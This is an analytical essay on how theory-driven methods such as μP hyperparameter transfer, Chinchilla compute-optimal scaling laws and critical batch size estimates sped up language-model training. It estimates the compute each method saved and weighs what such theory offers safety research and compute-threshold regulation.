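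They then trained a proxy with 10.8 billion parameters five times, at different learning rates, for about 500 billion tokens each. The best learning rate fell as training went on. Their μP rules don't cover this change, so they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the best learning rate and the number of tokens. Extending the line to 10 trillion tokens gave a learning rate of 3.85 × 10⁻⁴.

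The five proxy runs used 64.8 ZFLOPs, where one ZFLOP is 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Without μP, the team would have repeated the search at two larger widths to see how the best rate changed with size, using another 240.3 ZFLOPs. They estimated that the full run used about 98 times as much compute as the five proxy runs combined, or roughly 6,350 ZFLOPs. On these figures, μP saved compute equal to just under 4% of the full run. That makes s about 1.04 in the time-shift formula, so if effective compute grows 15x a year, the saving is equivalent to at most five days of growth.

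But the figure of 98 doesn't fit the model sizes in the same paper. Kim and colleagues elsewhere estimate training compute as six operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, the five proxy runs would take about 50 ZFLOPs, which is reasonably close to their own figure, and the full run about 1,020. The full run would then take 21 times as much compute as the five proxy runs together and 103 times as much as one of them. It looks as if they compared the full run with a single proxy run. If so, the saving was much larger.

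| What the full run cost 98 times as much as | Cost of the full run | Compute saved, as a share of the run | Time gained at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five proxy runs together | 6,350 ZFLOPs | 4% | 5 days |
| One proxy run | 1,270 ZFLOPs | 19% | 3 weeks |

Both estimates depend on a search that Kakao never ran. A team without μP might have searched at smaller widths or tried fewer learning rates, and used much less than 240 ZFLOPs.

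We also don't know whether the chosen learning rate was the best one, because testing others at full size was too expensive. The loss fell smoothly and the finished model scored well for its cost, but a merely decent learning rate might have produced the same results. Kim and colleagues did test their line on a smaller scale by fitting it to results from 255 to 350 billion tokens, and its predictions for about 500 billion were off by about 4% on average. If we extend that same fit to 10 trillion tokens, though, it gives a learning rate of about 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, a third higher than the one they used. The empirical fit across training length is therefore the weaker half of the method, and μP can't help with it.

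#### Why the gain could be larger

The calculation above includes only the compute used for searching. A developer with no good way to search would probably guess, and a bad guess wastes part of the main run.

The GPT-3 comparison gives a rough upper limit on this waste. If better settings alone let the 6.7-billion-parameter model match the 13-billion one, and the larger model took twice as much compute to train, then s is about 1.9 after subtracting the 7% for tuning. That is worth nearly three months. The true figure is surely lower, because the attention and the number format also changed. Developers also have better alternatives to guessing than they did in 2020.

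Good hyperparameter transfer may also speed up research. Engineers usually try new designs on small models first. If the hyperparameters stop working at a larger size, they may reject a good design because the learning rate was wrong. μP makes that mistake less likely, but nobody seems to have measured how often engineers make it.

### Who uses μP

The evidence that developers have adopted μP is good for open models and mostly indirect for the leading laboratories. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn et al., 2025) lists several developers that publish their training methods and have used some version of μP, including Cerebras, Cohere and the teams behind MiniCPM and Falcon-H1. Kakao now belongs on that list too. None of these developers builds the most capable models, so their savings did little to speed up frontier AI development.

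OpenAI knew about the method early on, because some of its staff co-authored *Tensor Programs V*. The GPT-4 technical report, published a year later, cites the paper. This suggests that OpenAI may have used the method to train GPT-4, but doesn't show that it did.

According to Kosson and colleagues, the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 model suggest that the company used μP. Developers often implement μP with multipliers, fixed numbers that scale the signal at particular layers. Finding multipliers in a model's files is a hint that it used μP, but not proof, because people also use them for other reasons. Yang, Hu and colleagues noticed that fairseq, an older software toolkit, already multiplied its embeddings by a factor that depended on width. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4. Its name suggests that it is related to μP, but the details are not public.

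At least some leading laboratories have probably used μP or something close to it, but we don't know how much they gained from it.

Developers also often use the name μP for a simplified version. Kakao changed the learning rates of the large hidden matrices with width, but kept the output layer's learning rate and starting scale fixed. Kosson and colleagues likewise left out μP's special treatment of the output layer and attention, because earlier experiments had shown that standard starting weights with a separate learning rate for each layer transfer just as well or better. In practice, developers mostly use a few of the theory's learning-rate rules.

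### Would laboratories have managed without it?

#### Fitting the learning rate by experiment

The main alternative to μP is to measure the best learning rate at several model sizes and fit a formula to the results, which requires no theory of infinitely wide networks. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws had already related the learning rate to model size before μP existed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fitted its own formula in 2024, and another group published one called Step Law in 2025.

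Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared the two approaches directly. They trained mixture-of-experts models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, at seven learning rates, and fitted this formula for the best one:

η ∝ N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35)

Doubling the number of parameters (N) lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the number of training tokens (D) lowers it by about 22%.

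They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using either this formula or settings transferred by μP from a 2-billion-parameter proxy. At both sizes, the models that used the formula did better on general knowledge tests throughout training. After a final phase on high-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.51% with the formula and 42.23% with μP on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions in English. On a Chinese equivalent, it scored 42.81% with the formula and 40.58% with μP.

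This is evidence against μP, but it isn't decisive, because the differences are small and the paper compares only one pair of runs at each size. The μP runs also used rules for longer training that other researchers added later, and one of those rules might explain the difference. A published formula has a drawback too, since a team that uses a different design or dataset may need to run new experiments to refit it.

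Zhou and colleagues also looked for the exploding signals that μP prevents and didn't find them. Their models used QK-Norm, a newer component that rescales the vectors in attention. When they removed its effect from the calculation, the signals in attention grew with width as the theory predicts. QK-Norm had already removed part of the problem, so μP probably helps newer designs less than it helped those of 2022.

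#### How much of μP is doing the work

Two studies that started from μP suggest that much simpler changes achieve most of its effect. Kosson and colleagues studied weight decay. At each step, AdamW, a popular version of Adam, shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is a decay setting. After a while, this shrinking balances the growth from training. From then on, the size of each update relative to the weights depends only on ηλ.

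If a model is m times wider, μP divides the learning rate of its hidden weights by m. Several groups found that this works well only if they also multiply the weight decay λ by m, which keeps the product of learning rate and weight decay the same. But then the wide model's relative updates eventually become as large as the narrow model's, which contradicts μP.

Kosson and colleagues took measurements inside language models during training and found that the contradiction is helpful. μP assumes that each update keeps lining up closely with the inputs a layer receives. In their experiments, this was true only briefly, at the start of training. One reason is that real batches are very large. Each token in a batch pushes the weights in a direction that strongly affects the model's response to that token and weakly affects its response to the others. If the tokens are unrelated, the combined effect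 of the others on the response to a token is about √(B/C) times as strong as that token's own effect, where B is the number of tokens in the batch and C is the layer's width. With the batches they used, of about a million tokens, and a width of 2,048, it is about 23 times as strong. The derivation of μP instead assumes that the width grows without limit and the batch size doesn't.

They conclude that μP helps mainly because it makes updates smaller early in training. Developers already do this with a warm-up, a period in which they gradually raise the learning rate. When the team added a second, exponential warm-up to the usual one, they got good transfer without μP, though this needed some tuning and was slightly less stable at high learning rates. Making the usual warm-up longer didn't work. They still recommend μP with adjusted weight decay as a practical method, even though they think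 it works for a different reason than the one originally given.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, identified four differences between μP and a standard set-up that divides every layer's learning rate by the width. They trained models with all 16 combinations of these differences, at widths from 128 to 2,048 and up to about a billion parameters.

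They judged each combination by three measures:

- how well a simple formula predicted the loss at different widths and learning rates
- whether small errors in the learning rate mattered more or less as models grew
- how good the loss would be in the limit of very large width

The standard set-up did nearly as well as μP on the last two measures, but its prediction error was about three times larger because training was unstable. When Kalra and Barkeshli changed only the embedding's learning rate, keeping it constant as the width grew, training became stable and the standard set-up matched μP on all three measures. When they lowered the embedding's learning rate in μP, training became unstable there too.

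Yang, Hu and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a lower overall learning rate would stop wide models from learning their embeddings. The theory was therefore right about the embedding layer, although most of its other rules seem to make little difference at this scale. Kalra and Barkeshli ran each combination only once. They also found that when the amount of data grew with the model, as it usually does in practice, most combinations reached almost the same loss in the limit of large width. If that holds for larger models, μP makes tuning easier but does little to improve a well-tuned model.

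This seems to conflict with the finding of Zhou and colleagues, who gained almost nothing from giving the embedding its own learning rate. The range of widths may explain the difference, since a rule about width should matter more over a wider range. Zhou and colleagues kept the proportions of their models fixed, so the largest model behind their formula was probably less than twice as wide as the smallest, while the widths in the other study varied by a factor of 16.

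Who funded and carried out this study is also relevant to the wider question of spillover. Kalra and Barkeshli thank the Simons collaboration on the physics of learning for funding, and Barkeshli also works at Meta's AI laboratory, so at least one employee of a large AI developer knew this result about efficient training before it was published.

#### How long the head start lasted

The conclusion that a longer warm-up or a higher learning rate for the embedding layer would have been enough relies on hindsight, because both studies began with μP and examined why it worked. A laboratory without μP would have had to notice that one layer was learning too slowly, when an unstable run has many other possible causes. Engineers might have needed a year or two to find that out, or they might have kept fitting formulas and never looked for the cause.

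Either way, the loss would have been modest. Laboratories could already fit learning rates by experiment, and the Kakao figures roughly measure the extra search this requires. A fair guess is therefore that μP is worth five days to three weeks to a developer whose next best option is a careful fit. It was probably worth more in 2022, when the alternative was often guesswork, and less to anyone who can reuse a formula that already fits their models. For the most advanced models, the gain depends on how much their developers spend, which they don't publish.

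### What μP adds to safety

Even if Chan is right that μP has no direct use in safety, it can make small models better stand-ins for large ones. Many safety researchers work with small models because the largest are too expensive or unavailable. When a small model and a large one behave differently, the cause might be their size or poor hyperparameters in one of them. For example, if a wide model's embedding has hardly learned, a researcher could easily mistake this tuning problem for an effect of scale.

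μP removes much of this confusion. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained a family of models with widths from 256 to 32,768 and the same settings. The wider models did as well as the narrower ones or better at almost every point in training. Without μP, wider models sometimes did worse. A researcher who wants to know how some behaviour changes with size would do well to start with a family like this.

*Tensor Programs V* also gives a good reason not to expect too much from small models. Transfer is only useful if the small model has the same best learning rate as the large one and still performs worse. If the two performed equally well, nobody would need to train the large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues describe the best learning rate as a coarse property that settles at a small width, and the function the network computes as a fine detail that settles much more slowly. They could not explain why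 this happens and left the question open.

Whether a model deceives its users depends on the function it computes. The 40-million-parameter proxy gave good hyperparameters for a model 168 times its size, but it couldn't have shown how the larger model would answer a difficult question or whether the answer would be honest.

Some behaviours might still stop changing at a small width, as the best learning rate does. A researcher could train μP models of different widths and measure how often each agrees with a user who is wrong. If that frequency levelled off at a small width, small models could predict it for large ones. If it kept changing, small models would not be a reliable guide to it. Kalra and Barkeshli's method could test such predictions by fitting a trend across widths and measuring the error, but they and the other groups have applied their methods to loss and standard capability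 tests. A safety funder could pay for the missing measurements of behaviour without making training cheaper.

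## Compute-optimal scaling laws

Engineers who have found good hyperparameters still have to decide how large a model to train and how much text to train it on. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. The compute-optimal split between model size and text is the one that gives the lowest loss. Better splits have probably saved far more compute than μP has, but theory contributed much less to finding them than it did to μP.

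### Two answers to the same question

The first influential answer came from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which measured the loss of language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Several of the researchers had trained as physicists. The loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, so each doubling of one quantity cut the loss by a fixed percentage (about 5% for model size), as long as the other two weren't limiting the model's performance. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss.

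Hestness and colleagues had reported similar power laws in 2017, but Kaplan and colleagues added new advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. They found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best amount of text as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Over the next two years, other developers trained models of up to 530 billion parameters on about the same amount of text.

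Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
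- They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the bottom of the resulting U-shaped curve.
- They fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

The three estimates of the exponent for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and the amount of training text should grow at roughly the same rate, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold.

To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Not all of that lead came from the split between parameters and data, because Chinchilla was also trained with a better optimizer and a more precise copy of its weights. In a smaller but cleaner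 comparison at 10²¹ operations, a model of the size their rule recommended (2.8 billion parameters) did better than one of roughly the size the 2020 rule recommended (4.7 billion).

### Deriving the best split

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because even that model could not predict every next word perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text.

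Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

This says that, at the best split, making the model 1% larger helps exactly as much as the lost 1% of text hurts. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

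If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute. If α is larger, the loss due to limited model size falls faster as the model grows, so more of any new compute should go to training on additional text.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They give these predictions for the two DeepMind models:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
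| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's penalty for limited text was nearly five times its penalty for limited size. Chinchilla's size penalty was 0.03 higher than Gopher's, but its text penalty was 0.09 lower, so its predicted loss was only about 0.06 lower. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, so this difference corresponds to a typical probability of 13.6% for Gopher and 14.4% for Chinchilla.

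### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained why their result differed from the 2020 one. In the 2020 experiments, every model used a schedule designed for a run of about 130 billion tokens, so shorter runs ended before the learning rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the 2020 result and then changing one thing at a time. Across more than 900 training runs, they tracked the exponent that determines how fast the best model size grows with compute.

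| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 experiments | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and one Adam setting for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The suspected cause had only a minor effect. Kaplan and colleagues left the last layer out of their compute estimates, which makes little difference for a large model but misses most of the compute for a very small one. Their warm-up lasted 3,000 steps at every size, so some small models should have finished training before the warm-up was over. Their batch size was also so large that the best small models would have trained for only a few hundred steps.

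All three problems distorted the results mainly at small compute budgets, where they made the best model size look too small. The best size therefore seemed to grow faster with compute than it does, and developers who extended that trend to large budgets built oversized models. Good hyperparameters for each size would have prevented much of this error.

The 2022 law also had mistakes, though they did less damage. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the DeepMind paper's charts and refitted the formula. The published version fitted these points badly. Its confidence interval for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the lead DeepMind researchers confirmed that the cause was their fitting program stopping too early.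 Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also added an error of about 13% to the text penalty.

The published formula gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The refitted formula, with α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, gives about 20, in line with the other two DeepMind methods. It predicts losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Under the refit, Chinchilla's split between parameters and tokens is almost exactly balanced, but its predicted advantage over Gopher is only about half as large as under the published formula.

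*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes DeepMind's third method as widely used. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 laws. When fitted to all the runs in one dataset, the new formula predicted much larger runs about as well as Chinchilla's, with an error of 2.3 compared with 2.5. When fitted to a more limited set of runs, it did far better, with an error of 1.6 compared with 9.8. The shape of the curve is still open to improvement, though neither result overturns the rough rule of equal growth.

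### How much compute the correction saved

With the refitted constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00. A model with the best split between parameters and training tokens, 47 billion parameters and about 890 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with half of Gopher's compute. The constants published in 2022 give a nearly fourfold reduction in compute, so the fitting errors alone almost double the apparent gain.

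Studies of algorithmic progress report similar figures. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated that switching from the 2020 law to the 2022 law cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.7 for a typical notable model of 2023. The switch makes up about 16%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012 that they account for. The gain from the switch grows with scale because the two laws agree for small models but diverge for larger ones.

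Both estimates assume that developers would otherwise have followed the 2020 law. Gundlach and colleagues point out that nobody knows which recipe many models followed, so they don't claim to have shown what the change caused.

At the growth rates used earlier (15x a year), a two- to fourfold saving in compute brings a given level of capability at most three to six months sooner. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 5 to 14 months. Using that range instead of the earlier efficiency figure widens the estimate to between two and a half and seven and a half months. By comparison, the estimate for μP was five days to three weeks.

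Adoption of these scaling laws is also much clearer than adoption of μP. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research groups that repeated the analysis in 2023 and 2024 and again found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. Chinchilla also took less compute to use, since a model with a quarter of the parameters needs about a quarter of the compute for each token it produces. The training figures don't include this reduction.

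It is harder to say how soon someone else would have found the mistake. Finding it required larger and more careful experiments but no new mathematics, and companies that were spending millions on oversized models had a strong reason to run those experiments. Yet more than two years passed between the two papers. A laboratory may also have noticed the mistake earlier and kept quiet, in which case the real gain was smaller.

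The formula also leaves out the effect of scaling laws on investment, which may have been larger. A company can more easily justify the expense of a model ten times larger if it can predict the model's loss. This effect comes mainly from the 2020 paper, which was wrong about the split but right that larger runs would continue to produce better models. The resulting speedup could easily exceed a few months, but it's very difficult to separate from the effects of everything else that drew money into AI.

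### Why developers now train past the optimum

The 2022 result is now commonly shortened to a rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that serves a model to millions of people also pays for every answer, which costs less with a smaller model. Many developers therefore choose a smaller model than the rule recommends and train it for much longer.

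The refitted formula can be used to estimate when training a smaller model on more data saves compute overall. To match Chinchilla's loss with half as many parameters, a 35-billion-parameter model would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla did, an extra 1.8 × 10²³ operations. Reading or producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the smaller model saves 7 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. These savings would offset the extra training compute after users had run about 2.5 trillion tokens through the model.

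Kakao trained its model, described in the previous section, on nearly 600 tokens per active parameter, or 65 per parameter if all are counted, which shows how far practice has moved from the 2022 rule of 20. That rule assumes every parameter is active on every token, so neither figure compares exactly with it, but both are well above 20. Data quality also matters. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found the best ratio was lower for higher-quality text.

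Developers who depart from the rule in this way can still use the formula behind it to calculate how much extra training a smaller model will need. But the formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not later stages such as reinforcement learning for reasoning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The Chinchilla rule therefore applies to a smaller part of what makes a model capable than it did in 2022.

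### What theory contributed

The compute-optimal recipe came from curve fitting. Two of DeepMind's three methods needed no theory beyond the assumption that a power law would continue, and only those two gave correct results. Kaplan and colleagues also presented their fits first and left theoretical analysis for later.

Hoffmann and colleagues took the shape of the formula from classical learning theory, where a standard approach splits a model's error into the error that no model can avoid, the error from the limited range of functions a finite model can represent, and the error from stopping after a finite number of training steps. Known results for simple cases suggested that the exponents α and β should both be about 1/2, but the fit gave 0.34 and 0.28.

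Someone who trusted the classical exponents in 2020 would have chosen the right recipe, even though they would have expected the loss to fall much faster than it does. This is because any two equal exponents imply that model size and training text should grow in proportion. The classical values come from the older theory of bounds and convergence rates, not from physics-style theory.

Physicists and their collaborators have since tried to explain the exponents. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, by Bahri, Kaplan and colleagues, relates them to the dimension of the data. If D examples are spread through d dimensions, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks as D^(−1/d). Halving the gap takes four times as many examples in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten. If the error depends on the gap, the loss falls as a power law, and the exponent is smaller when the data have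 more dimensions.

A different explanation starts from the idea that a task consists of many patterns, a few of them important and most of them minor. Suppose the pattern ranked k contributes k^(−1−α) to the loss, and a model of size N learns the N most important ones. The loss that remains is roughly

∫ from N to ∞ of k^(−1−α) dk = N^(−α)/α

This is again a power law in N. Maloney, Roberts and Sully solved a model of this kind in 2022, after Chinchilla, and found that model size and data should grow together. In 2024, Bordelon and colleagues also modeled the training process. In their model, loss can fall at different rates with training time and with model size, in which case the two should not grow equally.

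These models explain why the loss follows a power law, but they derive its exponent from another exponent, or a dimension, that researchers must assume or measure in the data. Measuring it for real language is difficult, partly because the important patterns depend on which features the network has learned.

According to the Fields Institute abstract, theory can account for the "main features" of scaling laws. Bordelon (2025), in *Scaling Limits for Learning*, calls his results on infinite limits a starting point for characterizing these laws. Simon and colleagues report that, as of April 2026, no framework could reliably predict scaling exponents in realistic settings from the data and architecture alone, though they single out a 2026 paper by Cagnetta and colleagues as progress. *Skaling* and *Ambiguous Fits* came out later that year and are still about choosing and fitting curves, which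 is weak evidence that the problem remains open.

Almost none of those three to six months counts as spillover from physics-style theory, because laboratories had the saving before physicists could explain it. The physicists at OpenAI may have been quicker than others to look for power laws, but that is a habit of mind rather than a theory, and Hestness and colleagues had already found such laws without their help.

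### Could a theory raise the exponents?

A theory that explained the exponents might also show how to improve them. Hoffmann and colleagues encouraged future researchers to raise the exponents, α and β. Doing so would help much more than an ordinary efficiency gain.

Consider a new method that does exactly as well as the old one at 10¹⁹ operations, the scale of a small experiment, but whose loss falls with an exponent 10% higher. To match what the old method achieves at 10²⁶ operations, it needs an amount of compute C′ such that

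(C′/10¹⁹)^1.1 = 10⁷

This gives C′ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵, a 4.3-fold saving in compute. By the time-shift formula, that is equivalent to about six and a half months. If the exponent doubled, the saving would be about 3,200-fold, or three years. The saving would also grow as developers used more compute, whereas a method that only halves the compute needed saves the same proportion at every scale.

Scaling exponents have changed before, when transformers replaced LSTMs, the design that dominated language modelling until 2017. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolate a gap of several hundred times at 2023 scales, although their largest model had only 29 million parameters. Most later changes to the transformer, and the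 choice between Adam and plain gradient descent, did not seem to affect the exponent.

Engineers found the transformer by experiment, without a theory of scaling exponents. Theorists have contributed more on data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Sorscher and colleagues that the loss can fall exponentially with the amount of data, instead of as a power law, if less useful examples are discarded in the right way. The hard part is finding the right way for a large and varied body of text, and laboratories already spend heavily on choosing data.

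Simon and colleagues also mention a solvable model by Bordelon and colleagues in which feature learning improves the scaling law for hard tasks, nearly doubling the exponent compared with lazy networks, whose features stay fixed. Language models already learn features, so their developers have this benefit without the theory.

Whether a theory could do more depends on what sets the exponents. If they come entirely from the data, no new architecture or optimizer can change them, and the theory would mostly save laboratories from searching for one that could. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that architecture and optimizer may matter too, so better exponents may be possible. A theory could then be valuable even without suggesting new designs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a change with a better exponent may look unimpressive in small experiments, so a laboratory could easily discard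 it. Someone who could calculate the exponent in advance would know which changes were worth testing at full scale.

A physics-style theory that predicts scaling exponents might also show how to raise them, and this is the strongest reason to worry about spillover from such work. The worry is still speculative, because nobody has yet used such a theory to raise an exponent in a leading model. But a funder who supports work on predicting exponents as safety research should have a specific safety use in mind and recognise that success would be very valuable to the companies that train the largest models.

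### Forecasts, compute thresholds and what loss leaves out

Scaling laws can be used for forecasting. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Governments and safety teams can use similar trends to estimate when models of a given overall quality will arrive and how much they will cost. These estimates require only the fitted curve. An explanation of the curve would help mainly by showing when it might bend, which is hard to tell from the data alone. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their results and warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size.

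Regulators also rely on the link between compute and capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Scaling laws give a good reason to count operations instead of parameters. Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, but Chinchilla was more capable.

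The same two models also show the weakness of a compute threshold, since they used about the same compute but differed by almost eight points on MMLU. A developer who trains past the optimum, as in the example above, uses 30% more compute without improving the loss, so they could cross a threshold with a model no more capable than one below it.

Compute thresholds also become less strict over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ two years later. Their range of 5 to 14 months gives 4 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴. Gundlach and colleagues think that efficiency has improved much more slowly for small runs than for large ones, so thresholds would loosen more slowly for developers with modest budgets.

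An accurate forecast of the loss is still a poor guide to specific dangerous abilities. Even an exact forecast of Chinchilla's loss would not have shown how it would compare with Gopher on particular MMLU subjects or on toxicity. Chinchilla had the lower loss and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects, but it did worse on four, including formal logic and moral scenarios. The average toxicity of its unprompted text was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference.

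Abilities can also change quickly while the loss changes slowly. If a task has 100 steps that must all go right, and mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. A long cyberattack or a difficult laboratory procedure could have this structure. An evaluator couldn't forecast the jump from the average loss over ordinary text alone, because they would need to know how many steps the task takes and how reliably smaller models perform each one.

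## Optimizers and batch sizes derived from theory

After choosing a model's size and the amount of training text, a developer still has to choose how many examples to use in each step and how to turn their gradients into weight updates. Theorists have influenced both choices. They have also worked out in unusual detail how gradient descent moves through the loss landscape, but that work has had no obvious practical benefit so far.

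### The critical batch size

A larger batch lets a developer spread each step over more chips and finish training in fewer steps, but beyond some size, extra examples add little. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) estimates this size by analysing a single training step.

Each example has its own gradient. Let G be the average gradient over all the data, and let tr(Σ) be the average squared distance between one example's gradient and G. The gradient noise scale is the ratio of this noise to the signal:

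B_noise ≈ tr(Σ) / |G|²

Suppose G has length 1 and the average squared distance is 1,000, so the noise scale is 1,000. Averaging over B examples divides the squared error by B. With a batch of 10, the squared error is therefore 100 times the squared length of G. With a batch of 1,000 the two are equal, and with 100,000 the squared error is 1% of the squared length, so doubling the batch again would barely improve the gradient.

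The next step is to find out how noise affects progress. If the loss has the same curvature h in every direction, a step of size ε changes the expected loss by

−ε|G|² + ½ε²h(|G|² + tr(Σ)/B)

The first term is the progress and the second is the cost of overshooting, which noise makes worse. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

A batch equal to the noise scale therefore makes half as much progress per step as an infinitely large one. Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E:

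(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest steps that could reach a given loss, and E_min is the fewest examples. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, which should roughly equal the noise scale averaged over the run. If S_min is 10,000 and E_min is 10 million, the critical batch size is 1,000:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 200 | 60,000 | 12 million |
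| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 5.5 and takes less than twice the compute. A further increase to 10,000 takes 5.5 times as much compute and cuts the number of steps by less than half.

McCandlish and colleagues admitted that the derivation makes many unfounded assumptions, so they tested it on image classifiers, a small language model and game-playing agents. The largest useful batch ranged from about 20 examples for a simple image model to more than 10 million observations for the video game Dota 2, and the noise scale usually predicted it to within about a factor of ten. For the full Dota game, they could compare the prediction only with the batch size the Dota team already used. The largest useful batch also typically grew at least tenfold during training. As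 a model improves, the average gradient shrinks, but the gradients for individual examples still point in different directions.

#### What later work found

Kaplan and colleagues applied the noise scale to language models in 2020. They reported that the best batch size depended only on the loss and was about one to two million tokens for the largest models they could train. OpenAI's GPT-3 report also mentions the noise scale.

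The noise scale has since done badly in a more direct test. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of two open language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training each checkpoint with several batch sizes. They measured the critical batch size as the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss after 2 billion tokens. Over the course of training, it rose quickly from near zero and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend. One likely reason is that its derivation assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in every direction, whereas language models are trained with Adam and have very uneven curvature.

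The idea of a critical batch size was still useful. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a small batch and doubled it twice as the critical size grew. This took 43% fewer steps than keeping the batch small, and the final loss was slightly lower (2.543 against 2.549). But a run that used the largest batch from the start took 75% fewer steps and reached 2.551. All three losses are within 0.01 of each other, the tolerance the team had used when measuring the critical size. The experiment shows that growing the batch does little harm, but it is weak evidence that doing so beats starting with a large one.

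Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters to measure how the critical batch size changes with scale. It grew by about 39% when they doubled the model size and the amount of text together, but by only about 6% when they doubled the model size alone, so most of the growth came from the extra text. They explain the small effect of model size with the same infinite-width theory as μP, in which widening an already wide network hardly changes how it trains and so should hardly change the critical batch size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, also found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and not on model size.
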